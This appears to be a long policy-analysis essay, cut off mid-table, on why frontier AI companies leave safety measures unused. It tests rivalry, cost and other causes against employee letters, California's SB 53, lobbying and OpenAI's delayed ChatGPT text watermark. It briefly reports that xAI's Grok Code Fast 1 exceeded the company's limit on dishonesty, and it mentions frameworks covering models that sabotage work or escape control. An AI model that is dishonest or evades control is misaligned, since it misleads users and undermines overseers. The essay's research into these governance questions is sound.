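In 2026, the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that works on protections for AI employees, was running a survey of staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. Coventry University's ethics board approved the survey, which relies on ordinary anonymity. The questions cover what worries employees, what stops them from speaking up, and how their companies deal with concerns. AIWI has promised a report but doesn't appear to have published any results by early December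 2026.

Every question in AIWI's survey is optional, including the one about which company a person works for. That should encourage nervous people to take part, but it makes differences between developers harder to find, and AIWI says it won't compare or rank them anyway. To keep out impostors, AIWI includes trivial questions that only insiders could answer and removes contradictory responses. It promises to collect no metadata, yet says it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. AIWI may mean two different kinds of data, but a cautious employee could notice the apparent contradiction and leave the survey. Since the questions are about raising concerns, outsiders will probably learn more from the answers about organisational failure than about why a company rejected a particular measure.

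### Pacing the Frontier

The largest public expression of employees' views so far is *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement from 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. In it, employees of frontier AI companies warn that AI capabilities may soon outrun people's ability to understand or control them. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They write that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

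The signatories don't ask anyone to slow down now. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them and said they didn't want a pause, only the option of one. Fortune (2026) put their number at more than 1,300 by September. They include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao.

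Most of them risked very little by signing. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). An Anthropic engineer who signed was publicly agreeing with the company's chief executive. Still, some people evidently saw a risk, since 267 of the 1,134 signatories (24%) are anonymous on the first day's list, which the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied.

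The signatories are also a small part of the workforce. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a count by Andrew Trask, who compared the number of signatures with the number of employees listed on LinkedIn.

| Company | Share who signed | Employees | Signatories |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 5,567 | 546 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 10,473 | 350 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 10,219 | 199 |
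| All three | 4.2% | 26,259 | 1,095 |

The figure for Google DeepMind is probably too high, because the signatories include people from other parts of Google, such as its cloud business. Treated as a survey, the statement shows only that at least 4% of these employees agree with it. The other 96% may have objected, hesitated or never seen it. But senior people signed at a much higher rate. The statement is unusual as employee evidence because some signatories decide how fast their companies go.

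The statement fits rivalry well as an explanation. Its signatories say that their companies can't slow down alone, and they ask for what a developer held back by rivalry would want. But the text already cited competitive pressure, so signatories couldn't give a different cause by signing. A company held back by cost could easily sign too, because the request doesn't commit it to anything and any slowdown would come later, if at all. If 90 in 100 executives held back by rivalry would sign, and 70 in 100 held back by cost would too, a signature would favour rivalry over cost by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.3.

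The careful wording that attracted so many people also makes each signature less informative. Mowshowitz thinks the drafters got about as many important people to sign as a text with this content could attract. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, complains that readers may take "emerging risks" to mean today's security breaches, while some signatories mean the end of humanity.

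The personal comments under the statement are more varied. Jon Wolverton, an engineer at Google, wrote that competition seems to constrain all the laboratories "to minimize their work on catastrophic risks". Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic said he had seen how the pace of AI puts pressure on laboratories to cut corners on safety. Wolverton and Hadfield come closest to explaining why safety measures go unused, and both blame the race, although neither names a measure. Other signatories raised different problems. Xerxes Dotiwalla of Google wrote that nobody can yet test whether an AI will keep behaving well when it matters, which is a problem of incapacity. His colleague Toby Scales worried about the demands of capital markets, which is closer to cost.

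Only 70 of the first 1,134 signatories left a comment, so the comments illustrate signatories' views but don't show how common those views are. This evidence also isn't independent of the evidence from whistleblowers, since Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, was a signatory.

### Asking the companies themselves

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI, grades AI developers on safety and sends them questionnaires. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that five of nine companies answered in 2026, while Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not. Three of those four received failing grades. Careless companies may be less willing to answer, but the graders also used the answers, so not answering may itself have lowered a company's grade.

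The most useful parts of a company's official reply are specific answers that make it look bad. In replies from 2025 that the Future of Life Institute published, Anthropic and Google DeepMind said their whistleblowing policies explicitly covered five kinds of concern, including violations of the company's own safety framework. xAI ticked only violations of law. An xAI employee who noticed that Grok Code Fast 1 exceeded the company's limit on dishonesty could therefore not count on that policy when reporting it. This makes organisational failure at xAI somewhat more plausible, because employees had one fewer safe way to report problems to senior management.

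### What employees are in a position to know

Like many whistleblowers, most employees who answer a survey weren't at the meeting where executives turned a measure down. A survey that asked 500 safety engineers about the executives' motives would therefore collect guesses, many based on the same office rumours. A better survey would ask each person about their own experience.

| Cause | A useful question | Who could answer it |
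| --- | --- | --- |
| Doubt | How likely is it that the measure works? | Engineers who tested it |
| Incapacity | Could your team have had it running by the launch? | Engineers who would have built it |
| Organisational failure | Whose job was it to decide? | Staff who recommended it |
| Cost | Would you have used it if it had caused no delay? | The executives who decided |
| Rivalry | Would you have used it if every competitor had to? | The executives who decided |
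| Ideology | Would you have used it if it had been free and certain to work? | The executives who decided |

Ordinary staff can therefore provide good evidence about the first three causes. If most of the engineers say that a monitor works and was ready, and they know whose decision it was, an investigator can focus on cost, rivalry and ideology. Only a few people at the top can tell those three apart, and they have the strongest reasons to give a convenient answer. Their behaviour once the same rule binds their competitors is harder to fake than their answers.

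## What happens when rules or rivals change

An executive who says "we would use this measure if our competitors had to" is describing a situation that hasn't happened, but occasionally a new law brings it about. This creates a natural experiment, in which an outside event changes one possible cause of a developer's conduct and observers can see whether the conduct changes too. If it doesn't, that cause probably wasn't the reason for the conduct, provided the change was large enough to matter.

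### Comparing conduct before and after

The simplest method is a before-and-after comparison. Suppose a law requires five developers to publish their test results from January, and the share of their models with published results rises from 40% to 70%. The law may have caused the whole rise, or customers may have begun to demand the results in the same months. A method called difference-in-differences deals with part of this problem by adding firms that the law doesn't cover. If their share rose from 40% to 60% over the same period, the estimate is:

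effect of the law = (70 − 40) − (60 − 40) = 10 percentage points

This works only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the law. Economists can often make that plausible with hundreds of firms and many years of data, but there are only a handful of frontier developers.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) shows how little can be proved from such a small group. A panel of seven experts graded nine companies in summer 2026, and the previous edition came out in the winter when SB 53 took effect. The table uses the index's point scale, where a C is worth 2.0 and an F 0. It leaves out the French company Mistral, which had no earlier grade.

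| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 0 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | −0.3 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 0 |
| Meta | D | D+ | +0.3 |
| xAI | D | F | −1.0 |
| Z.ai | D | D− | −0.3 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | 0 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | −1.0 |

The five American developers' scores fell by 0.2 points on average, while those of the three Chinese developers, which SB 53 probably doesn't cover, fell by 0.43. The difference-in-differences estimate of the law's effect is therefore an improvement of 0.23 points. Excluding DeepSeek changes the estimate to −0.05, which suggests the law did slight harm. The letter grades are also crude, since xAI's score of 0.65 only just missed a D−. The panel had also changed its criteria, adding indicators for military use and for harm caused by the companies' products.

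Developers also know about laws before they take effect. California's governor signed SB 53 three months before it took effect, and legislators had been debating stricter rules since 2024. By the end of 2025, METR had counted twelve companies with published safety frameworks. If some of them published early because they expected a law, comparing developers' behaviour before and after 1 January 2026 would understate the law's effect, because part of that effect came before the law was in force.

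Other events of early 2026 could have changed developers' conduct. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, lists several. In April Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself, and the White House began to consider government checks before release. In June the White House settled for a voluntary scheme. Meanwhile Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let a government body test their models. A developer that tested more carefully that spring may have been responding to any of these events.

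### California's SB 53

SB 53 required little that was new, so it is a weak test of how developers respond when rules change. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called the bill's approach "very light-touch" and said the bill was much narrower than SB 1047. Kumayama, Levi and colleagues, in *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model*, point out that it creates no new liability for harm. CSIS likewise found that across the states, the strictest bills failed and bills that mirrored existing industry practice became law. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it wrote that the requirements would formalise what it and many other developers already did.

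Companies now had to put their promises in a document that the state could enforce, so what they chose to include is informative.

In December 2025, shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate document for this purpose, the Frontier Compliance Framework. It describes how the company handles risks from cyberattacks, from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and from models that sabotage work or escape control. The Responsible Scaling Policy, which then still contained the promise to pause, remained voluntary. According to Gallagher, California can enforce only the new framework, which she calls "significantly thinner" because it defines tiers of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them.

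Anthropic said its voluntary policy would continue to set out what it considers best practice, even where this goes beyond the law or differs from it. The policy also gives a practical reason, which is that it uses "catastrophic risk" in the ordinary sense, while SB 53 defines the term by the number of casualties and the dollar value of damage. This suggests that Anthropic wanted to be able to improve its policy without checking each sentence against a statute.

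Legal caution would have led to the same two documents. A developer that falls short of its legal framework risks a penalty, so its lawyers will want to include only promises it is certain to keep, and the promise to pause depended on disputable judgments about whether a model had crossed a threshold. Concern about cost would also have led to these documents, because a company that expects a safeguard to be too expensive has a reason to keep it out of an enforceable text.

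Anthropic dropped the promise to pause two months later. Karnofsky had been pushing for a new policy since February 2025, so the company probably knew in December that the promise might not last. But SB 53 would have let Anthropic drop the promise from the legal document too, as long as it published the new version with a justification. This counts against the suspicion that Anthropic needed a separate document to change its mind. Keeping the promise out of the legal document mainly protected Anthropic in case a model crossed a threshold while the promise was still in force, which fits both caution and cost as motives.

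OpenAI's behaviour suggests that the law encourages this arrangement. On 28 May 2026 it published its own legal document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, designed to meet "baseline legal requirements" in California and Europe. OpenAI (2026) describes the older Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law. Three months earlier, the Midas Project had accused the company of breaking SB 53 by neglecting a safeguard in the Preparedness Framework. That accusation gave OpenAI a reason to separate the two documents, but so did European enforcement, which was due in August.

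OpenAI's legal document does commit the company not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, although OpenAI decides what is acceptable. OpenAI also describes most of the document's tiers for loss of control as exploratory.

A second California law helps test the cost explanation. AB 2013, which took effect at about the same time, requires developers to publish information about their training data. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) describes how they responded. OpenAI posted a short document of general statements, including one that it also uses synthetic data. Google posted a similarly brief document covering all its AI services, and xAI challenged the law in court, arguing that disclosure would give others a "roadmap" to its training methods. The documents were vague even though more detail would not have committed the companies to an expensive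 safeguard. Legal caution and trade secrets are evidently enough to produce thin legal documents, so the thinness of Anthropic's is weak evidence for the cost explanation.

Anthropic also wrote that SB 53 would ensure that companies couldn't abandon such commitments "quietly". The law doesn't stop Anthropic from quietly abandoning commitments in its own voluntary policy, though Anthropic did drop the pause openly. Zhu found that the legal document lists the changes between four versions, but that Anthropic has withdrawn the first three from the site that hosted them, so readers can't check the listed changes.

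Zhu's figures also allow a rough comparison of the periods before and after January 2026. The developers' own accounts left 60% of the material changes to their frameworks unidentified or only partly identified before that date, and 67% after it. Zhu warns that three revisions before the date and five after it are too few to support a causal claim. The rise also depends on how his counts are grouped.

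| Revisions compared | Before 1 January 2026 | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All eight with a published account | 92 of 153 (60%) | 160 of 239 (67%) |
| Only Anthropic and Google DeepMind | 68 of 111 (61%) | 71 of 113 (63%) |
| All eight, plus xAI's unexplained revisions | 136 of 197 (69%) | 204 of 283 (72%) |

Only Anthropic and Google DeepMind made such revisions both before and after the law. Anthropic's share rose from 56% to 67%, and Google DeepMind's fell from 75% to 48%. Most of the overall rise comes from Meta, Microsoft and Naver, whose only revisions in the comparison came after the law.

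Even a reliable rise wouldn't show that SB 53 had failed, because the law requires companies to justify material changes but not to list them. A company can explain at length why it rewrote its framework and leave out much of what it altered. That wouldn't excuse xAI, because Zhu found no account of any kind for its revision of June 2026, six months after the law took effect. If xAI published no justification, and the law covers the company, effort is unlikely to be the reason, since a justification takes only a page or two. Organisational failure or a belief that the state wouldn't enforce the rule is more plausible. Zhu looked at change logs, marked-up versions and announcements, so he could have missed a justification published in another form.

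### Meta and xAI under the same law

Meta and xAI had the lowest grades of the American developers before SB 53, so they had the most room to improve, but they moved in opposite directions. Meta's 2026 revision added 57 commitments, strengthened 13, and weakened, removed or relocated 11. xAI's June revision added 10, strengthened 10, and weakened, removed or relocated 24.

The law could have caused Meta's improvement, but Meta had also changed its leadership. The Future of Life Institute notes that the company put more emphasis on catastrophic risks after a reshuffle in 2025. Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist and a prominent critic of such worries, left that November. Alexandr Wang, who now leads its work on superintelligence, wrote before he joined that such systems could help people make biological weapons. If ideology had kept Meta from writing a fuller framework, new leaders could have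 removed that obstacle without any law.

Observers can also mistake a change in reporting for a change in conduct. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's table listed xAI's framework as "substantially implemented" and the extent of Meta's implementation as unclear. By July 2026, it listed Meta's framework as substantially implemented and xAI's as only "in progress". But xAI had answered the institute's questionnaire in 2025 and didn't in 2026, when Meta did, so the table may mostly reflect which company was describing itself favourably at the time.

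### Europe's code of practice

In the summer of 2025, Meta refused to sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and said that other parts would harm innovation and that the copyright rules overreached.

xAI's partial signature is the more informative of the two decisions. A company that signs one chapter can't object to signing as such, and the chapters that xAI refused deal with transparency and copyright. Its lawsuit against AB 2013 also concerns disclosure about training. Together they suggest that xAI particularly wants to keep its data and methods private, which could be about cost, competition or both. They offer no sign that it rejects safety rules on principle.

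Kaplan's reasons are harder to classify. Legal uncertainty is a burden, but a complaint that a rule goes too far could come from a company that doubts the extra measures or one that doesn't want to pay for them. Meta's later conduct gives some evidence about one measure. The code asks signatories to describe how they intend a model to behave, including which principles it should follow and what it should refuse. The institute reports that Meta has since promised to publish such descriptions for each of its frontier systems, so it probably didn't refuse to sign because it doubted they were useful. It seems to have objected more to answering to regulators for the descriptions than to publishing them.

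Whether a company signed the code doesn't reliably predict what it publishes. xAI had published no detailed description of this kind by June 2026, and neither had Google, which signed the whole code. Mistral also signed it, but has no published safety framework and received the lowest grade in the index. Some of this may be misleading, because the code requires signatories to report to the EU's AI Office, which may have documents that the public doesn't.

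Meta's incentive to sign may have grown since 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act against both signatories and non-signatories. But as of early December, neither Meta nor xAI appears to have changed its position on the code. The latest framework that Zhu collected from each company also dates from before August. Meta had finished its revision by early June, so if European enforcement influenced the text, it did so before enforcement began. A comparison of frameworks from before and after 2 August would miss that influence, and four months is in any case a short time to expect a visible response.

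### "We would if others did"

A developer that leaves a safety measure unused because of competition should welcome a rule requiring every developer to use it. The Future of Life Institute's *Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025) records what the main American developers did when legislators proposed such rules.

| Developer | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | Federal law overriding state AI laws (2025) |
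| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Raised concerns, then gave cautious support | Endorsed it | Opposed it |
| OpenAI | Opposed it | No public position | Supported it |
| Google DeepMind | Opposed it | A trade group representing Google opposed it | Wanted federal leadership on several issues |
| Meta | Lobbied against it | No public position | Supported it |
| xAI | Elon Musk supported it publicly | No public position | No public position |

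Anthropic's claim to be held back by rivalry seems to pass this test, and OpenAI, Google and Meta would seem to fail it if they made the same claim. A developer can still want a common rule while opposing a particular bill, though. SB 1047 included the much-criticised shutdown requirement, which none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York contains. OpenAI objected that SB 1047's requirements would put American firms at a disadvantage. This is also an argument from rivalry, because a California law doesn't bind developers in China.

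A company that objects only to a bill's faults should accept the same measure once those faults are fixed. Proposals to require outside evaluation test whether companies do. In 2024 OpenAI said that a group of requirements, including outside evaluation, would hinder innovation. Legislators added a similar duty to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote, and New York's legislators dropped one after fierce opposition. In 2026 Illinois passed SB 315, which requires outside evaluation. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it, while a trade association that includes Google and Meta opposed it.

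OpenAI's support for SB 315 fits the idea that it disliked SB 1047 but would accept outside evaluation in a better bill. But by 2026, according to the index, OpenAI already used outside testers more than most of its competitors did. The Illinois requirement would therefore be less of a burden on OpenAI than on a competitor that used no outside testers, and a company might support a rule for that reason alone.

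An objection is easier to believe when it comes with evidence. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, examined 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. For comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, and universities, governments and civil society groups supplied much more research. A company that calls a bill unworkable without offering evidence tells a regulator very little about its reasons. Critics who say that companies shaped a rule need evidence too. Tran and colleagues repeat a warning from earlier research that a rule matching a group's wishes doesn't prove that the group captured the process. Several developers were better suited by SB 53 once audits were dropped, but that alone doesn't show that they caused the change.

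A developer that blames rivalry for leaving safety measures unused can consistently support overriding state laws only if a federal rule replaces them. Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in 2025 and dropped it. In March 2026 the White House recommended overriding state laws, but Gallagher notes that it did not recommend requiring safety frameworks or independent checks at the federal level. A developer that backed such a plan would be helping to remove a common rule without replacing it, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it would adopt safety measures if its rivals did. OpenAI and Meta argued for national uniformity in general terms, so an investigator needs to know whether they would have accepted uniformity with no safety rules at all.

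The claim can also be untestable, depending on who "others" includes. Anthropic and OpenAI have both endorsed having an option to slow or pause frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind has said he would support a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, these offers apply only if well-funded companies in several countries, including China, stop at the same time on identical and verifiable terms. That condition may be sensible, but it has never been met, so no natural experiment has shown what the companies would do.

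### Money and draft laws

Political spending costs more than a press release. According to the index, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, co-founded the campaign group Leading the Future with the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. The group has raised more than $125 million since mid-2025 to fight "burdensome regulation", which it takes to include compulsory safety testing before release. By May 2026 it had spent almost $16 million on candidates who favour a national framework. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards and planned to back 30 to 50 candidates.

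Brockman's involvement is evidence against rivalry as his own motive, because someone worried only about competitors should want compulsory testing for everyone. It is weaker evidence about OpenAI, which endorsed the Illinois law and, according to its head of global affairs, doesn't directly fund such groups. Anthropic's gift is a stronger signal than its endorsements, but still a modest one. Gallagher put the company's annualized revenue at nearly $20 billion in the spring, so the gift was about 0.1% of a year's revenue. A company that already had most of the safeguards might also pay that much to impose their cost on competitors.

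Supporting SB 53 was even easier for Anthropic because, by its own account, the law required what it already did. A developer that leaves safety measures unused because of their cost could support such a law as easily as one that does so because of competition. Endorsing a rule is better evidence of a developer's reasons when the rule would force it to do something it doesn't yet do.

The laws that a developer drafts itself are more revealing. Anthropic says it can't commit alone to security strong enough to stop state-backed thieves, and recommends that standard for the whole industry. If rivalry is the reason, Anthropic should want a law that requires such security of every developer. CSIS compared Anthropic's 2025 proposal for transparency legislation with eight other frameworks, and was surprised to find that only Anthropic's had no measures to protect model weights.

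This is moderate evidence against rivalry as the explanation. Anthropic wrote the proposal months before it gave up its own commitment, and it wanted a disclosure law that did not specify technical methods. It may also have asked for what it thought Congress would pass.

A later draft bill raises the same problem. Anthropic had been circulating it confidentially in Congress when Politico published it in October 2026. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill already under discussion. Under the draft, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by convincing a court of an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic conceded that the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite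 it.

The draft is better evidence than an endorsement because Anthropic didn't write it for the public. A developer that leaves safety measures unused only because its competitors won't adopt them should want regulators to be able to stop those competitors quickly, and this draft would have made that difficult. The draft fits a company that wants common rules but doesn't want to give a government much power over its own releases, perhaps because of the cost or because it distrusts the government's judgment. Lawmakers' resistance could also explain the draft. If members of Congress had rejected an earlier, stricter version from Anthropic, rivalry would again be the better explanation.

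### When a competitor moves first

A competitor's product launch changes a developer's competitive position without changing the law or the price of a safety measure, so it is a cleaner test than legislation of whether rivalry affects safety decisions. The ideal case would be a developer that had set a testing schedule, learned that a competitor was about to launch, and then shortened the tests.

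The closest public example comes from the Tech Justice Law Project's complaint, which alleges that competition led OpenAI to rush its tests of GPT-4o in May 2024. OpenAI launched the model the day before Google's annual developer conference, which fits the allegation. But companies often time announcements to overshadow a competitor's, even when the product has been ready for weeks. Comparing the tests OpenAI ran with a testing plan from before it knew Google's date would largely settle whether OpenAI rushed its tests because of competition.

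Longer trends are less useful for inferring developers' reasons. The Decoder mentions reports from April 2025 that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Competition increased over those two years, but OpenAI also automated more of its testing and became a larger business with more products to launch. Rivalry, cost and better tools could each have shortened the reviews.

Several developers have made their safety rules depend partly on what competitors do. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause under which it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. Under its conditions, OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed and that its adjustment wouldn't meaningfully add to them. It would also announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards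 at a more protective level. Reviewers for the index saw a similar attitude at all the developers they assessed, and said that Google DeepMind had in effect voided its earlier commitments to pause.

Such a clause shows that OpenAI expected rivalry to put pressure on its safeguards. It doesn't show that rivalry has yet made OpenAI drop one, and no developer appears to have publicly invoked such a clause by early December 2026. Perhaps no competitor has released a system that qualifies, or developers may have easier ways to get the same result. OpenAI would have to announce an adjustment under the clause, whereas it could release GPT-5.3-Codex without the disputed safeguards by reading its own framework narrowly. An investigator who waits for a company to invoke its clause may therefore miss the decisions that competition affected.

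Under the escape clause in its earlier policy, GovAI notes, Anthropic promised that if it lowered its protections because of a competitor, it would invest significantly in persuading the US government to act. That promise would have been a good test of whether rivalry or cost was holding the company back, since a developer held back by rivalry has much more reason to seek government action. The current policy has only a general aim of policy advocacy, which is harder to check.

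Competitors can also raise the standard. Under its current policy, Anthropic commits to making "a significant effort" to match a competitor's safeguard if it is significantly better and Anthropic could match it at similar or lower cost, though it wouldn't necessarily delay a model to do so. OpenAI's expanded monitoring of its models' reasoning, announced in August 2026, might be such a case. If the monitoring is clearly better than Anthropic's and Anthropic doesn't match it, Anthropic can't blame a competitor's weaker safeguards for that gap. Building a similar system would prove less, because Anthropic was already planning to log all its critical development work and search the logs with AI before OpenAI's announcement.

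## A diagnosis worked through: the ChatGPT text watermark

OpenAI had a hidden watermark for ChatGPT's text ready in about 2023, but it didn't start marking users' text until October 2026. Outsiders know more about this delay than about most because they can draw on the company's statements, a leak of internal documents, the behaviour of competitors that marked their own text, and a law that eventually required marking. No single source establishes why OpenAI waited, so an investigator needs a method for combining the evidence.

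### Tests for a single case

Process tracing, a method from political science, tests rival explanations of an event by looking for the traces each would have left. Stephen Van Evera, in *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science* (1997), classifies these tests by whether the prediction being tested is certain and whether it is unique. A prediction is certain if the explanation is very unlikely to be true when the prediction fails, and unique if it follows from no rival explanation.

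A hoop test uses a prediction that is certain but not unique. To be guilty of a murder, a suspect must have been in town that night, so an alibi from another country clears him, but being in town proves little because thousands of other people were there too. A smoking-gun test uses a prediction that is unique but not certain. A suspect seen holding a smoking gun over the body is very probably guilty, but most murderers avoid being seen like that, so the lack of a witness hardly helps a suspect. Van Evera calls a test doubly decisive if the prediction is both certain and unique, and a straw in the wind if it is neither.

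Andrew Bennett and Jeffrey Checkel's collection *Process Tracing* (2015) adds rules of good practice, such as considering many rival explanations, testing them all equally hard, and allowing for the motives of whoever supplied the evidence. Bennett also restates Van Evera's tests as probabilities, as the table does with invented numbers.

| Test | Chance of finding the evidence if the explanation is true | Chance if it is false | Effect on the odds if found | Effect if not found |
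| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hoop | 98% | 60% | × 1.6 | × 0.05 |
| Smoking gun | 30% | 1% | × 30 | × 0.7 |
| Doubly decisive | 98% | 1% | × 98 | × 0.02 |
| Straw in the wind | 60% | 40% | × 1.5 | × 0.7 |

Tasha Fairfield and Andrew Charman go further in *Social Inquiry and Bayesian Inference* (2022). They replace the four categories with a likelihood ratio for every piece of evidence, which the investigator estimates by imagining a world in which each explanation is true and asking how surprising the evidence would be there. The explanations have to exclude one another. The investigator also has to weigh each new item in the light of those already counted:

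probability of A and B = probability of A × probability of B once A is known

If B was bound to turn up with A whichever explanation is true, B adds nothing.

### What OpenAI built and what leaked

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next word or word fragment from several plausible candidates. A statistical watermark uses a secret key to slightly favour some candidates, so a detector with the key finds more of them in the resulting text than chance would explain.

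In 2022, OpenAI hired a researcher to work on text watermarks, according to Partnership on AI's *How OpenAI is building disclosure into every DALL·E image*, a case study written by OpenAI. The Decoder (2024) traces the watermarking tool to Scott Aaronson, a computer science professor who spent two years on a safety project at the company. At the end of 2022, he said OpenAI planned to present the work in more detail within months, but the company didn't.

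In January 2023 OpenAI released a classifier that tried to recognise AI writing without a watermark. It withdrew the classifier in July because its accuracy was low and people might rely on it for important decisions despite the warnings. The company therefore had a recent bad experience with detecting AI text when the watermark was nearly ready.

The Wall Street Journal revealed the watermark in August 2024, citing internal documents and people familiar with the matter. Staff had argued about it for roughly two years, and it had been ready for about a year. One source said that releasing it was "just a matter of pressing a button". According to the documents, the watermark was 99.9% effective if ChatGPT had written enough of the text.

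The documents also described two surveys from April 2023. In the first, people around the world supported the idea of an AI detection tool by four to one. This is probably the poll of 18,000 people in nine countries that OpenAI mentions in its case study. In the second, OpenAI surveyed ChatGPT users, and nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less. In the same survey, 69% expected detection to lead to false accusations, but this finding received less attention.

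The Decoder reports that OpenAI discussed the watermark again in early June 2024 and decided to look at less controversial alternatives. The company wanted a plan by the autumn for influencing public opinion and legislation on watermarking, and an internal document warned that without one it would risk its "credibility as responsible actors". OpenAI evidently knew that waiting could damage its reputation.

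After the Journal's report, OpenAI confirmed that the tool existed and gave its reasons for holding it back. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI can detect text generated by ChatGPT* (2024) summarises them. The watermark survived paraphrasing, but translating the text or rewording it with another AI model could remove it. The watermark might also stigmatise people who write in English as a second language and use ChatGPT for help. Even a low rate of false alarms would produce many of them across a large volume of text. For example, if a detector wrongly flagged one human-written essay in 1,000 and schools checked 50 million such essays, 50,000 would be wrongly flagged.

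The worry about circumvention is a doubt about whether the watermark would work. The harm to non-native speakers is harder to classify, because it would be a side effect of a watermark that works. OpenAI may have cared about these people for their own sake or because it could lose them as customers, and it would have said the same thing in both cases. Below, "doubt" means OpenAI thought the watermark would do too little good, or too much harm to others, to be worth releasing, and "user loss" means it feared losing business.

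### How "use less" became "quit"

Losing users could count as either cost or rivalry, depending on where the users would go. Willison (2024), in *There's a Tool to Catch Students Cheating With ChatGPT*, quotes the Journal's full sentence, in which almost three in ten of these users expected to cut back on ChatGPT "if it deployed watermarks and a rival didn’t". The wording is the newspaper's, and OpenAI's questionnaire isn't public, but the company evidently asked users about a case where a competitor had no watermark.

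That condition makes rivalry more likely than the shortened versions of the finding suggest, though it doesn't rule out cost. Some of the 30% would presumably switch to the rival, while others dislike hidden marks enough to write more of their own text even if every chatbot used them. In the adoption model's terms, the survey measured *C* (the measure's own cost) and *D* (the loss to rivals) together. To separate them, OpenAI would have had to ask a second question about how users would respond if all chatbots marked their text. No answer to such a question is public, but a fall from 30% to 5% would mean that most of the loss was due to rivalry, while a result still near 30% would make cost the better explanation.

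Most readers never saw the condition about a rival. In its opening paragraphs, which OODA Loop reproduces, the Journal says only that nearly a third of loyal users would be "turned off". TechSpot reported that users would use ChatGPT "less often" but didn't mention the rival, and concluded that this lost use was probably the main reason OpenAI hesitated. BGR wrote that about a third of users would stop using the chatbot, and Cloud Wars also wrote that 30% would stop.

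Suppose the 30% use ChatGPT as much as everyone else. OpenAI would lose 3% of its traffic if each of them cut their use by a tenth, but 30% if they all quit. A reader of the later reports would therefore overestimate the threat to OpenAI's business and would probably conclude that OpenAI held back the watermark because of cost. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Scraps ChatGPT Watermarking Plans* also described a delay as a withdrawal, although OpenAI had said that it was still considering the method.

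### Which explanations survive

Hoop tests rule out three of the six causes. Incapacity wasn't the reason, because OpenAI confirmed that it had a working tool. Organisational failure would mean that nobody dealt with the question, but staff debated it for two years, perhaps indecisively, and in June 2024 chose to pursue alternatives. A developer that opposed marking on principle wouldn't have marked images either, but OpenAI began attaching content credentials to images from DALL·E 3 in 2024.

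Technical drawbacks are also unlikely to be the reason. The leaked documents indicated that the watermark didn't make ChatGPT's text worse. *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (Puccetti, 2026), an expert study for the European Commission, likewise found that marking methods don't significantly lower the quality of text and need little computing compared with generating it.

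The user-loss explanation passes its hoop test. If it is correct, the managers must have had a reason to expect user loss before they decided, and the survey dates from some months before the tool was ready. The explanation that OpenAI doubted the tool also passes, since the weaknesses the company described are real.

OpenAI's treatment of images is a harder test of the explanation that it held back the text watermark out of doubt. In its case study, OpenAI wrote that anyone can remove an image's metadata by taking a screenshot, yet it added metadata to its images anyway. Easy removal therefore can't have been enough to stop it from marking text. OpenAI can answer that it considers images and audio riskier than text, and that signed metadata can't produce false alarms. These differences are reasonable, but they mean that the explanation depends on false accusations and the lower stakes of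 text as well as on circumvention.

No public evidence is conclusive for either explanation. The survey isn't conclusive, because companies often ask customers about a planned change and then decide on other grounds. A memo promising to release the watermark as soon as Google's chatbot had one would be close to conclusive.

### Combining the evidence

Only weaker evidence is left, so the investigator has to combine it. The calculation below uses illustrative probabilities and starts with even odds between doubt and user loss.

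| Evidence | Probability if doubt | Probability if user loss | Likelihood ratio for user loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's public statement | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
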